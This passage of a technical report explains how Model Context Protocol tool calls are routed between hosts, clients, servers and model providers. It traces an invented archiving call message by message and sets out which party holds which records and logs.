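# Where tool execution happens under the Model Context Protocol

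## What the Model Context Protocol connects

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications call tools run by separate programs. A chat assistant might use it to search a folder, query a database or post a message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have since adopted it. The standard specifies the format of messages between the application and the programs that run the tools. It does not specify who owns those programs, which machines they run on or who is told what they did, so these details have to be determined for each deployment.

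A language model produces text. If someone asks a model with no tools to delete a file, it can write the command, but the person has to run it. A model with tools also only produces text, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a format that the surrounding application recognises. The file isn't deleted until a program acts on that text. "Claude deleted the file" is therefore shorthand for saying that Claude wrote a request and a program with permission to delete files carried it out.

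Developers connected models to programs in this way before MCP. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), Anthropic explained that a standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection. With a shared format, a developer can write one connector for Google Drive that works with any application that follows MCP.

### The parties to a tool call

Suppose an employee asks Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, to tell her team's Slack channel that the meeting is at three. She has already installed a small program on her laptop that can post to Slack. The table lists who and what is involved.

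| Term | Meaning | In the Slack example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The company that runs the model and answers requests for its output | Anthropic |
| Host | The AI application that holds the conversation, calls the model and decides which servers to connect to | Claude Desktop |
| Client | The component inside the host that exchanges MCP messages with exactly one server | The part of Claude Desktop that handles the Slack connection |
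| Server | The program that offers tools over MCP and carries out the calls it receives | The small program that posts to Slack |
| Tool | A named operation that a server offers | "Post a message", with a channel and a text as arguments |
| Server operator | The person or company on whose machine or account the server runs | The employee |

The *Architecture* chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification lists only three components: host, client and server. An investigator also needs the terms "model provider" and "server operator", which name the people and companies behind the software.

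Everyday usage of these terms is looser than in the table. The specification uses "client" for a part inside the AI application, but Anthropic's 2024 announcement used "MCP clients" for the applications themselves, as many people still do. An MCP server is a program that may well run on the same laptop as the host, although the word "server" suggests a machine in a data centre.

The company that writes a server also may not be the one that operates it. Anthropic published a ready-made Slack server along with the standard. If the employee installed that server, the tool still ran on her laptop with her access to Slack, even though Anthropic supplied the model, the host application and the server's code. Writing the code would not let Anthropic see what the program did there unless the code sent that information back.

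### One client for each server

A host may connect to many servers, but it creates a separate client for each. The specification's diagram shows a host with three clients, one for a server that handles files, one for a database server on the same machine, and one for a server on the internet. The servers have no MCP connection to each other.

The Model Context Protocol specification is designed to limit what servers see. A server should receive only the context it needs, the full conversation history stays with the host, and the host controls any interaction between servers. The host is therefore the only place where an investigator can see the whole conversation and the calls to every server, since each server's log covers only its own calls.

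The separation between servers applies only to MCP messages, so two servers running under one user account on a laptop can often still read the same files. Information can also pass between servers through the conversation. For example, the host may give the model a result from the database server, and the model may then include part of it in the arguments of a call to Slack.

### Messages, results and effects

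MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling a named operation in another program. A request is structured text containing an identifier, a method name and parameters. For a tool call, the method is `tools/call`. The response repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error. Messages travel over one of two transports, stdio or Streamable HTTP.

A tool result is what the server returns to the client after a tool call. A tool effect is what the call changed or disclosed, whether or not the result mentions it. In the Slack example, the result might read "Message posted", while the effect is that everyone in the channel can see the message and Slack holds a copy.

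The Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, which defines the basic messages, gives every result a field named `resultType`, where the value `complete` indicates that the request finished successfully. The server fills in that field. If the request is to post a message to a channel, a faulty or dishonest server can return `complete` without posting it, or can post it to a second channel without reporting that.

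Accurate tool results can also contain little detail. A Model Context Protocol blog post of November 2026 describes a draft extension for moving files. In its example, a tool exports a company's orders as a file of about 200 megabytes, but the text meant for the model is one short sentence reporting the export. The download address is in a separate metadata field that the client keeps from the model, and the file itself travels outside the MCP messages. The draft has no reference implementation yet, but it illustrates a common gap between what a tool does and what the model sees. A tool that rewrites a thousand database rows, for example, returns whatever summary its author thought useful.

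A tool call can have an effect without returning a result. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists differences from the previous revision, if a response stream breaks over Streamable HTTP, the request in progress is lost and the client must send it again under a new identifier. If the server had already posted a Slack message when the connection broke, and has no safeguard against repeats, the channel gets the message twice but the client gets one result, so counting results would undercount the effects.

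### How the standard developed and who decides on it

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. The company released it on 25 November 2024 with software development kits, support for local servers in Claude Desktop, and ready-made servers for systems such as Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Postgres.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. Anthropic founded the new body with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and promised that the project's way of making decisions would not change.

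That seems to have held. The project's Core Maintainers decide which proposals enter the specification. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) signed the August 2026 roadmap notice, *The New MCP Roadmap*, as Lead Maintainers, so one of the two creators still leads the work. Governance matters less for tracing a tool call, however. The foundation hosts a specification and supporting software, and MCP messages run between a client and a server, so following the standard does not route anyone's tool calls through the foundation.

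The current revision is named for its publication date, 2026-07-28. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) called it the fifth release of the specification. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. That figure shows how much developers use the standard, but it is a poor measure of the number of servers in operation because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

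The maintainers froze a release candidate of this revision on 21 May 2026 and changed some spellings before the final text, so guides based on the candidate may give values that a log search won't find. For example, when a server needs more information to finish a call, it returns `input_required` under the final specification, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the candidate gives the value as `inputRequired`.

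The maintainers plan to release the next revision on 30 March 2027 instead of in December 2026, according to the 16 November update of the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap. From then on, they intend to publish revisions every March and September. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so old and new ways of doing the same thing will overlap.

### What "stateless" means

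The largest change in the 2026-07-28 revision made MCP stateless, which means each request contains all the information a server needs to process it.

Under the previous revision, 2025-11-25, a client had to open with a handshake. It sent an `initialize` message, and the two sides established which protocol version to use and which features each supported. Over Streamable HTTP, the server could then issue a session identifier, `Mcp-Session-Id`, which the client repeated on every later request. This worked well for one application talking to one program but badly for large services, because a company running many copies of a server had to either send each client back to the copy that held its session or have all the copies share a store of sessions. Hefner and Roth proposed removing the handshake so that every request could be understood on its own, which they wanted for simplicity, scalability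 and reliability.

The current revision removes both the handshake and the session. Every request includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities in the `_meta` metadata field, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. A client can first call `server/discover`, which every server must implement, to learn what the server supports, or it can call a tool directly. Two calls from the same conversation may go to different copies of the server, perhaps on different machines, and neither copy needs information about the other.

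The protocol is stateless in this sense, but the programs that use it can store as much data as they need. In the release candidate post's shopping basket example, the model calls a tool named `create_basket`, the server returns a `basket_id`, and the model passes that identifier back as an argument when it calls `add_item`. The server keeps the basket in its own storage between the two calls. An operator can also log every call and keep the logs for years.

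The end of sessions makes it harder to reconstruct events from a server's log. In older logs, a session identifier linked a client's calls, and the current specification has no direct replacement. Clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection, and the Model Context Protocol text on statelessness warns servers against treating an open connection, or even a running process, as a stand-in for a conversation. A server's log can therefore mix calls from several conversations. Separating them requires an identifier such as the `basket_id`, the host's own records, or trace context, meaning identifiers passed along with a request so that records kept by different programs can be joined.

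A client should give its name and version with each request, and a server should do the same with each result, but the protocol does not verify these names. A log entry that lists Claude Desktop as the caller could therefore come from another program. The specification intends the names for display, logging and debugging, and advises against using them for security decisions.

None of this helps with deployments that still run older software, which the specification allows for by including rules for dealing with servers on earlier revisions. A completed `initialize` exchange or a server-issued `Mcp-Session-Id` in a log is a sign that the connection used an earlier revision.

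### What to establish about a deployment

Every product in the Slack example has a familiar name, but an investigator could not have told from the names alone that the call ran on an employee's laptop. An investigator has to find out four things.

- Who runs the host? It holds the whole conversation and decides which servers to connect to. Claude Desktop runs on the user's computer, while an assistant on a website runs largely on its maker's machines, and that maker may also be the model provider.
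- Where does the server run? The tool acts from that machine, with whatever permissions and passwords the server has there, and the operator can stop it or read its logs.
- Who wrote the server? The author settled what each tool does and how much of it the result mentions. The operator may never have read the code.
- Who learns what it did? The server operator, whoever runs the host, the model provider and an outside service such as Slack may each hold a different part of the answer, and possibly none of them holds all of it.

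## One tool call, followed from the model to its effect and back

In this invented example, a sales manager asks an office assistant on her laptop to archive the customer records that nobody has touched since 2019. The assistant is the host. It uses Claude through Anthropic's API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to the model. It also has an MCP connection over Streamable HTTP to a server that her employer's IT department runs on an office machine.

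The server archives 412 records, emails 9 account owners about it, and copies 38 MB of data to an outside storage company. It then returns the tool result "Archived 412 records." The manager reads that the job is done, but nothing on her screen mentions the emails or the copy.

### Two interfaces that meet in the host

The host exchanges messages with the model provider in the provider's own format. It sends the conversation and the definitions of the available tools, receives the model's request to use one, and later sends the outcome back as input. The client and server exchange `tools/list` and `tools/call` requests and their results as MCP messages. Only the host takes part in both exchanges, and its code copies information between them.

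The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not define how the host communicates with the model, which is up to the host and the model provider. The diagram in the protocol's *Tools* (2026) chapter can obscure this because it shows the model selecting a tool and the client returning the result to the model, as if the model also exchanged MCP messages.

The two formats use different names for much of the same information, so the names in a log often show which interface the log came from.

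| Information | Anthropic's API | MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What arguments the tool accepts | `input_schema` | `inputSchema` |
| The request to use the tool | a `tool_use` block | a `tools/call` request |
| The arguments | `input` | `arguments` |
| The outcome | a `tool_result` block | a response containing `result` |
| The mark of a failed tool | `is_error` | `isError` |

### The call, message by message

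The messages below leave out some fields. The first comes from the client, which requests a list of the server's tools.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
 "params": {"_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The server writes the reply.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
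  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "archive_records",
    "description": "Archive customer records with no recent activity.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"inactive_since": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["inactive_since"]}}]}}
```

Whoever wrote the server also wrote the description, which here omits the emails and the copy. Clients may reuse a saved tool list, so a server's log can contain a tool call with no `tools/list` request near it.

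The host now sends Anthropic a request containing the manager's message, any earlier conversation and the tool's definition, with the schema field renamed to Anthropic's spelling. Anthropic therefore receives the definition even if the model never calls the tool. The tool's name in the request may differ from its name on the server, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients tell such tools apart, for example by prefixing the name with a server identifier. The same tool might then appear as `crm_archive_records` in Anthropic's records and as `archive_records` in the server's log.

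Anthropic's API returns the model's output, which includes this block:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "archive_records",
 "input": {"inactive_since": "2019-12-31"}}
```

The model has generated the tool's name and the date, but no record has changed yet. The application that receives a plain `tool_use` block handles the call. Anthropic's machines, however, run a few tools, such as web search and code execution, and the API labels the blocks for those calls `server_tool_use`, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

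Before calling the server, the assistant shows the manager the tool's name and the date, and she approves. The specification recommends this kind of confirmation but doesn't require it. Her approval doesn't cover the emails or the storage company, because the assistant can show her only the server's description and the model's arguments, and neither mentions them. A server can attach annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, but clients must treat those as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

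The client then writes the tool call.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "archive_records",
   "arguments": {"inactive_since": "2019-12-31"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "office-assistant", "version": "3.2"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
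```

The server receives a date, but not the manager's sentence, the rest of the conversation or the name of the model. It also doesn't receive `toolu_01`, because MCP doesn't require the client to pass on the provider's identifier. The client's own identifier, 2, is a poor substitute for searching logs. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a client to reuse an identifier once the earlier request is no longer waiting for its response, so the same number can recur many times. To match Anthropic's record of the request with the server's record of the call, an investigator will usually need the host's records, or will have to compare times and arguments.

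The call may also be visible to network equipment between the laptop and the server. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement's example request, the client repeats the method and the tool's name in two HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A server's author can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers. The headers let a load balancer direct requests without reading the message body, and its log could show that someone called `archive_records`.

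The server's code then finds the matching records and marks them as archived in the database, sends nine emails through the company's mail system, and uploads 38 MB to the storage company. It reaches all three systems over ordinary connections, without MCP, using whatever credentials the IT department gave it.

The server then writes the tool result.

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
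  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Archived 412 records."}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The host copies the text into a block for Anthropic.

```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01",
 "content": "Archived 412 records."}
```

It sends this block in a new request, with the conversation so far. Under the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the block goes in a message with the role `user`, the same role as the manager's typed request, so an investigator reading the provider's records can't assume that everything under that role came from a person. The model takes the 21 characters as input and writes, "Done. I've archived 412 customer records." The host displays that sentence to the manager.

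### How the host decides what reaches the model

In the example the host copied the whole result, but the application's code determines what goes into the `tool_result` block, and Anthropic's API accepts a block with no content. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model.

Length is a common reason for withholding some or all of a result from the model. Xpoz's *How to increase the default token limit in Claude Code*, a vendor's help page, reproduces an error from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which refused a tool's result because it contained 25,013 tokens (the units of text that models process) and the limit was 25,000. Users can change that limit in the settings, so the model may receive different results for two people running the same host and server. Refusing a result doesn't undo the tool's effects,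 because the tool has already run.

A server can also mark part of a result as meant for the user. For example, the archive server could have returned a second piece of text, "Emailed 9 account owners", with the annotation `"audience": ["user"]`. The other permitted value is `assistant`, and a part can have both. The Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) chapter describes these annotations as hints that clients can use to filter what they include. One host might show the line to the manager and keep it from the model, while another might ignore the annotation and send everything to Anthropic, and the server's log would look the same in both cases.

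#### Errors

MCP reports failures in two ways. A protocol error means that something was wrong with the request or that the server failed to process it. For example, if the client named a tool that doesn't exist, the server would return a JSON-RPC `error` instead of a `result`. A tool execution error comes inside an ordinary result with `isError` set to `true`. If the model gave the archive tool a date in the wrong format, the tool might return this kind of error with text explaining the problem, so that the model can try again.

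According to the specification, "Clients **MAY** provide protocol errors to language models", although the model is less likely to recover from them, and "Clients **SHOULD** provide tool execution errors to language models". In technical standards, "may" gives permission and "should" makes a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason. A host can therefore drop every protocol error and still comply fully. Dropping a tool execution error goes against a recommendation but doesn't break a requirement.

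Model Context Protocol's reference page for its PHP SDK, *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, states that tool errors should go inside the result because the model couldn't see them otherwise. This overstates the specification, which allows a client to pass a protocol error on to the model, but it's a sensible warning to server authors who can't know which hosts will do so.

Dropped errors matter most when the tool has already done something. Suppose the archive server had archived all 412 records, then crashed while sending the emails and returned a protocol error. The host might send Anthropic an empty result or its own message that the tool was unavailable. The model would probably tell the manager that archiving had failed, and Anthropic's records would be consistent with that, even though all 412 items had been archived. An empty or failed result in the provider's records therefore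 doesn't show that the tool changed nothing.

#### Structured content

A tool result can carry data in two places. The `content` field holds text, images and similar items. The optional `structuredContent` field holds data in a form that a program can process directly. The archive server could have returned its sentence in the first field and this in the second:

```json
"structuredContent": {"archived": 412, "owners_emailed": 9,
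                      "megabytes_copied": 38}
```

The specification's rules about `structuredContent` don't settle whether the client should pass the model `content`, `structuredContent` or both. If the tool's definition includes an output schema, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should check that it does. A server that returns structured content should also put the same data into `content` as text, for older clients. The chapter notes that an output schema can help models interpret the data, which suggests that models will receive some of it.

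In one of its own examples, a tool lists two users. The text gives their names and email addresses, and the structured data gives the same details plus their account numbers. A host that passes on only the text would leave the model without the account numbers.

Hosts differ in which parts of a tool result they pass to the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of the source code of 18 open-source projects, has 19 entries because one project behaves differently in its Python and .NET versions. Ten entries passed only `content` to the model. Four preferred `structuredContent` and dropped the text when both were present, four passed both, and one passed both when available but could fall back on either. One of the ten, the crewAI framework, passed only the first piece of text, so it would also have lost the line about nine emails in the earlier example.

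For the archive call, ten of these hosts would have sent the provider 21 characters, four would have sent three numbers, including the email and megabyte counts, and five would have sent everything. The server would have behaved the same way in each case.

The survey covers only open-source hosts, but *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped* (Beno, 2026) reports tests of several commercial ones from the outside. Beno built a server that put a different random marker in each field, then asked the model to repeat every marker it could see. In Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, the model repeated only markers from `content`. When the server left `content` empty, the model reported nothing, even though Cursor displayed the structured data to the user. A reply on Cursor's forum confirmed the fault. Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications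 passed the structured data to the model and gave it priority over the text.

The test is good evidence because a model can't repeat a random marker it never received. A missing marker is weaker evidence, but the pattern held across three models and a restart. A screenshot of a tool result in a host's window therefore doesn't establish that the model or its provider received that result.

Preferring `structuredContent` causes trouble too. A bug report about GitLab's *MCP server* describes a Claude Code user who asked for data such as a list of merge requests and got only page-numbering details. The server had put the list in `content` and the page numbers in `structuredContent`, and Claude Code prioritized `structuredContent`.

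Many servers avoid the problem by using only one field. The June survey's companion, *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, read the code of 22 popular servers and found that 19 sent only `content`. It picked servers to illustrate different approaches, so the proportion is only a rough guide. For servers that use both fields, the answer depends on the host and its version. According to Beno, in May 2026 the Core Maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify the matter, and the final text of the July revision leaves it open.

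### What each party holds afterwards

The table lists what reached each party in the original example, where the server sent only its 21 characters and the host passed them all on. Some parties may have deleted their copies or never saved any.

| Party | What reached it | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User (the sales manager) | Her own request, the approval prompt and the assistant's answer | Any notice of the emails or the copy |
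| Host (the assistant on her laptop) | The whole conversation, the tool's definition, the tool call, the complete tool result and the identifiers from both interfaces | The server's code, and any notice of the emails or the copy |
| Model provider (Anthropic) | The conversation and tool definition as the host sent them, the model's request to use the tool, and the text "Archived 412 records." | The MCP messages themselves, and any notice of the emails or the copy |
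| Server operator (the IT department) | The tool call with its date, the changes in the database and, if the server logs them, the emails and the upload | The manager's wording, the rest of the conversation and the assistant's answer |
| Storage company | 38 MB of data, the time of the upload and the account that sent it | The tool call, its result and any sign that an AI application prompted the upload |

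The host has the fullest record of the messages, but it has no more information than Anthropic about the effects, because both received the same sentence from the server. The nine account owners, who appear nowhere in the messages, have better evidence of the emails than either of them. A provider that also runs the host has the host's records too, but these add no information about the effects.

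Anthropic's own systems produced the `tool_use` block, so it can establish first-hand that the model generated a request for `archive_records` with a particular date. This doesn't prove that the call took place, since the manager could have refused it. Anthropic can also establish what text the host sent back.

The number 412, by contrast, came from the server's code, perhaps from a line that counts the matching records and inserts the total into a sentence. If that line ran before the archiving and the database then rejected 12 of the records, the total in the sentence would still be 412. It would also be 412 if the server's author had written the code to return the sentence as soon as the job joined a queue, before any records were archived. Anthropic would receive the same 21 characters in each case. Anthropic explains that when an application runs a tool, Claude never receives the code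 behind it and "only receives the schema you provided and the result you returned."

So the provider's copy of the result is the server's report, which the host relayed and could have altered. Anthropic's API checks the format of what it receives and rejects, for example, a message that puts text before a result block. But it has no connection to the database, the mail system or the storage company, so it can't check whether the report is accurate.

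Repetition can make the server's statement "Archived 412 records." look stronger than it is. In the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the application resends the earlier messages along with the tool result. If the manager keeps talking to the assistant, the statement may go to Anthropic with every further request, alongside the model's own claim to have archived the records. All the copies of the statement in Anthropic's records would still come from one line of the server's code.

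## Who runs the host, and when it is the model provider

In the archive example, Anthropic received only what the office assistant's code sent it. If Anthropic had run the client itself, it would have received the server's reply directly. How much a model provider sees therefore depends mainly on who runs the host and the client inside it.

Product names are a poor guide to who runs the host. OpenAI runs a public MCP server for searching its documentation, and its *Docs MCP* page explains how to add the server to Cursor and Claude Code. Once a Claude Code user follows those instructions, an Anthropic application can call an OpenAI server. OpenAI receives the tool call as the server operator, while Anthropic, in the usual setup, receives the conversation as the model provider.

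Most deployments fit one of four arrangements:

- A third party's application calls the provider's API and runs its own MCP client.
- The provider's own application, with the client inside it, runs on the user's machine.
- The provider's cloud service runs the client.
- Someone other than the model's developer runs the model, either because the developer published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or because a cloud company resells it.

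### Signs of who runs the client

API records often show whether the application or the model provider handles a tool call. In Anthropic's API, a plain `tool_use` block means the application must handle the call, while an `mcp_tool_use` block means Anthropic's service called the MCP server. The equivalent of `mcp_tool_use` in OpenAI's Responses API is an `mcp_call` item.

The application's source code can also show whether the provider or the application connects to the MCP server. The provider connects when the code sends Anthropic a request with an `mcp_servers` field, or sends OpenAI a request that lists a tool of type `mcp`. If the code opens its own connection to a server, the connection stays in the application. Anthropic also publishes helper functions that convert MCP tools into its API's format. Anthropic's name on them can mislead an investigator, but they run inside the developer's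 application, which still makes the connection.

For an investigator who has only the server's log, the network address each call came from is better evidence of who runs the host than the client's stated name, which the protocol doesn't verify. However, a proxy or tunnel can hide the original address.

### A third party's application

The archive example shows the first arrangement, in which the application's code carries everything between the model and the server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this separation as a security boundary that the protocol's design prioritizes.

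If the user reaches such an application through a website, the MCP connection may never pass through her machine, and the software company that runs the application has the logs.

#### What 1,723 open-source applications do

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined how applications of this kind connect to servers. Its 46 GitHub searches returned 21,355 repositories. The study kept the 6,994 that had at least ten stars, at least 10 KB of content and an update since January 2024.

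Many of these weren't applications. The researchers read a random 68 by hand and found only 21 that used MCP servers as a host does. The others were mostly servers, software kits and documentation. The researchers then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to sort the whole set. It sorted 65 of the 68 hand-read repositories correctly and never labelled a non-application as an application. They did a further check of 30 repositories and removed a few that were mislabelled or had disappeared, which left 1,723 applications.

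To classify these, the researchers read 50 applications, drew up categories and had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, apply them to the rest. For each set of questions, the model read up to 20 relevant files from an application and could answer "Unsure". The researchers resolved most of the unsure cases themselves. In a check of 30 random applications, 96.5% of the model's definite labels were correct, so classification errors probably don't change the overall findings.

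| Feature | Share of applications |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps its list of servers in a file | 85.2% |
| Uses an official MCP software kit | 81.1% |
| Can block individual tools or servers according to the user's settings | 77.2% |
| Stops for a person's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |

Given the first figure, a configuration file is the obvious place to start looking for servers. Of the applications that used a file, only 30.7% named it `mcp.json`, so searching for that name would miss most of them. Searching file contents for terms such as `mcpServers` should work better. Nearly a quarter of applications used a database, sometimes alongside a file, and a few hard-coded the server's address or took it from the command line.

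A search for the official software kits would miss the 18.9% of applications whose developers wrote their own client code, even though such a client can follow the protocol.

The approval figure matters most for deciding whether a person knew about a call. In 62.8% of the applications, the model's request was enough to run any tool that was switched on. NextChat, for example, passes the request straight to the server and logs it, while ChatMCP first shows a dialog that the user has to answer. The other 37.2% have an approval step in their code, but some let the user turn it off. For example, 5ire, another chat application, offers to allow a tool permanently.

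Majeed and colleagues also found logging in 90.8% of applications. An application could qualify by logging only its connections or errors, so the figure doesn't show how many keep the arguments and results of each call.

The study can't show how common these practices are in closed products such as ChatGPT or Claude Desktop, because the researchers needed source code. A company with a legal department and millions of users may handle approvals quite differently from a small volunteer project. The figures also count applications, not users, so a little-used open-source project carries as much weight as a popular one. The researchers read the code without running it, so they couldn't observe what an application sent to a model provider or how a particular user had configured it.

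### The provider's application on the user's machine

Claude Code can run on a programmer's laptop, start an MCP server there, and communicate with it over stdio. Anthropic wrote Claude Code, which is the host in this setup, but the MCP messages pass between two programs on the laptop. Anthropic doesn't need to receive any more data than it would if the host were a third party's application.

However, the company that writes the application can also program it to upload other records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention* page, organisations can use its Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of local sessions in Claude Code and Cowork, another Anthropic application. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years by default, or for a period that the organisation sets. A tool call that ran entirely on a laptop in 2026 might therefore remain in a transcript held by Anthropic until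 2032. An investigator would still have to check whether the transcript contains the full tool result or only the text that the model received.

The application's maker may also differ from the company running the model. Claude Code can use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. It then signs in with the customer's cloud credentials and follows the cloud environment's retention setting, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The account Claude Code uses is therefore worth checking before anyone asks Anthropic for records.

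### The provider's cloud service as the client

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer to run the MCP client. A developer's application sends one request containing the conversation and the MCP server's address. The provider's machines fetch the list of tools, run the model, call the server, add the server's reply to the model's input and return the outcome to the application.

When the model provider calls the servers, it does part of the host's work. The developer's application still holds the conversation and decides which servers to use. "Who runs the host?" may then have two correct answers, so an investigator should also ask who runs the client.

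#### What the API records

According to Anthropic's *MCP connector* page as of November 2026, the response contains an `mcp_tool_use` block with the server name, tool name and arguments. An `mcp_tool_result` block follows with the server's content and an error flag. A beta version introduced in September adds an `mcp_tool_listing` block, which records the tool definitions the server returned.

OpenAI puts the tool definitions in an `mcp_list_tools` item. Its `mcp_call` item holds the arguments and the server's output, and has an `error` field for protocol errors, tool execution errors and failed connections. When the provider runs the host, its own client receives these errors, whereas a third party's application could drop any of them before they reached the provider.

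The recorded tool definitions can be older than the call. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* explains that the API doesn't request the tool list again while the earlier one remains in the model's context. Anthropic similarly lets developers keep the list fixed. This keeps the model's instructions stable, but the server's operator can still change what the tool does. An old description in the provider's records is therefore weak evidence of how the tool behaved during the call.

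#### Connections to private servers

Both services reach servers over Streamable HTTP or over HTTP with server-sent events (SSE), an older MCP transport. Anthropic's connector can't start a stdio server, and the server must have a public web address. OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel connects a private server to OpenAI without exposing it to the internet. Anthropic lists its own MCP tunnels as a research preview. A server behind an office firewall may therefore receive calls from a model provider.

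OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running longer tasks, is more flexible. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, OpenAI opens an HTTP connection by default, but the developer can have the session's environment open it instead. That environment can be the customer's own machine or one that OpenAI hosts, and it can also start stdio servers. A server address of `localhost`, which normally means "this machine", refers to the environment and not to the user's laptop. The `connection_origin` setting shows which program opened an HTTP connection.

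#### Approvals and credentials

By default, OpenAI's Responses API requires approval before it sends data to a remote server. The response contains an `mcp_approval_request` with the tool and its arguments, and the application must send back an `mcp_approval_response` before the call runs. Each approval covers one call. A developer can turn approval off for chosen tools or for the whole server by setting `require_approval`.

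OpenAI sends the approval request to the application, where the developer can write code that approves every request without showing it to anyone. An approval in the log therefore doesn't prove that a person read the request.

Anthropic's connector documentation describes no equivalent pause. All of a server's tools are on by default, and developers can enable or disable them individually. If a developer wants a human to confirm changes to data, Anthropic recommends disabling the tools that make those changes. If such a tool stays enabled, Claude can call it and receive its result within a single API request, so the application has no chance to intervene.

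Many servers also require the caller to prove that a user has granted access, usually through OAuth, which lets a user authorize one service to act on another without sharing a password. In both companies' APIs, the developer's application obtains the OAuth token and includes it in the request. OpenAI states that the Responses API doesn't store the token, so the application has to send it every time. With Anthropic's Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API, developers can store credentials in a vault that the provider keeps. In each case, the server may record the user's account next to one of the provider's network addresses.

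### Connectors in Claude and ChatGPT

ChatGPT and Claude users can connect outside services without writing code. Anthropic calls these connections connectors, and OpenAI now calls many of them apps. When someone uses one on either product's website, the provider runs the host as well as the model and can receive the server's complete reply.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that, for a business using ChatGPT, an administrator first adds a custom MCP app, and each user then links their own account, through OAuth where the app needs it. The administrator's record can therefore show that the app was available, but whether a particular employee could use it depends on whether that employee had linked an account.

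Desktop applications are harder to classify because a single conversation can include tools reached by different routes. Claude Desktop can start a local server on the laptop, as in the Slack example, while a remote connector on the same account may go through Anthropic's cloud. The remote server's log should show which machine contacted it.

Organisations may be able to get the host's records from the provider. OpenAI offers its Enterprise and Edu customers logs and metadata from ChatGPT workspaces for use in their own audit systems. Anthropic's Compliance API also covers chats on the Claude website. These records are worth checking when the employee's screen shows only the assistant's summary.

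### Open-weight and resold models

If a hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the hospital is the model provider in the sense used here. The company that trained the model doesn't receive the prompts, the tool calls or the results unless some other software in the deployment sends them.

The same cloud brand can cover different arrangements for resold models. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf, for Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Amazon is the data processor for Amazon Bedrock, which is also part of AWS, so knowing that a customer uses Claude through AWS isn't enough to tell who received the prompts. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

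In February 2025, Purilla told a customer on Microsoft's support forum that Microsoft similarly stored prompts and outputs from OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment for 30 days to check for abuse (*Azure OpenAI*, 2025). The terms may have changed since then, so they are worth checking before relying on this answer.

The choice of cloud can also rule out a provider-run client. Anthropic listed its connector as unavailable on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI in a spring 2026 version of the connector's documentation. An application using Claude on either platform then had to reach MCP servers some other way, most likely through its own client.

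The claim that the developer receives nothing may not hold for Anthropic's most capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for what it calls Covered Models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform that offers them. On Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company. But Anthropic says the purpose of retention is to find misuse that becomes visible only across many requests, and it allows a small group of approved reviewers to read flagged content. The policy describes this review the same way for all platforms, so keeping the data with the cloud company doesn't rule out access by Anthropic.

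### What the model's developer can see

The table shows what normally applies in each arrangement. The first two rows apply when the application uses the developer's own API. The last row describes a cloud service where the cloud company processes the data, and does not account for any safety review of Covered Models.

| Arrangement | Tool definitions | Arguments | Full result | Text passed to the model | Effect |
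| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third party's application | Yes, as the application sends them | Yes, as the model wrote them | Only if the application forwards it all | Yes | No |
| Provider's application on the user's machine | Yes, as the application sends them | Yes, as the model wrote them | Only if the application forwards or uploads it all | Yes | No |
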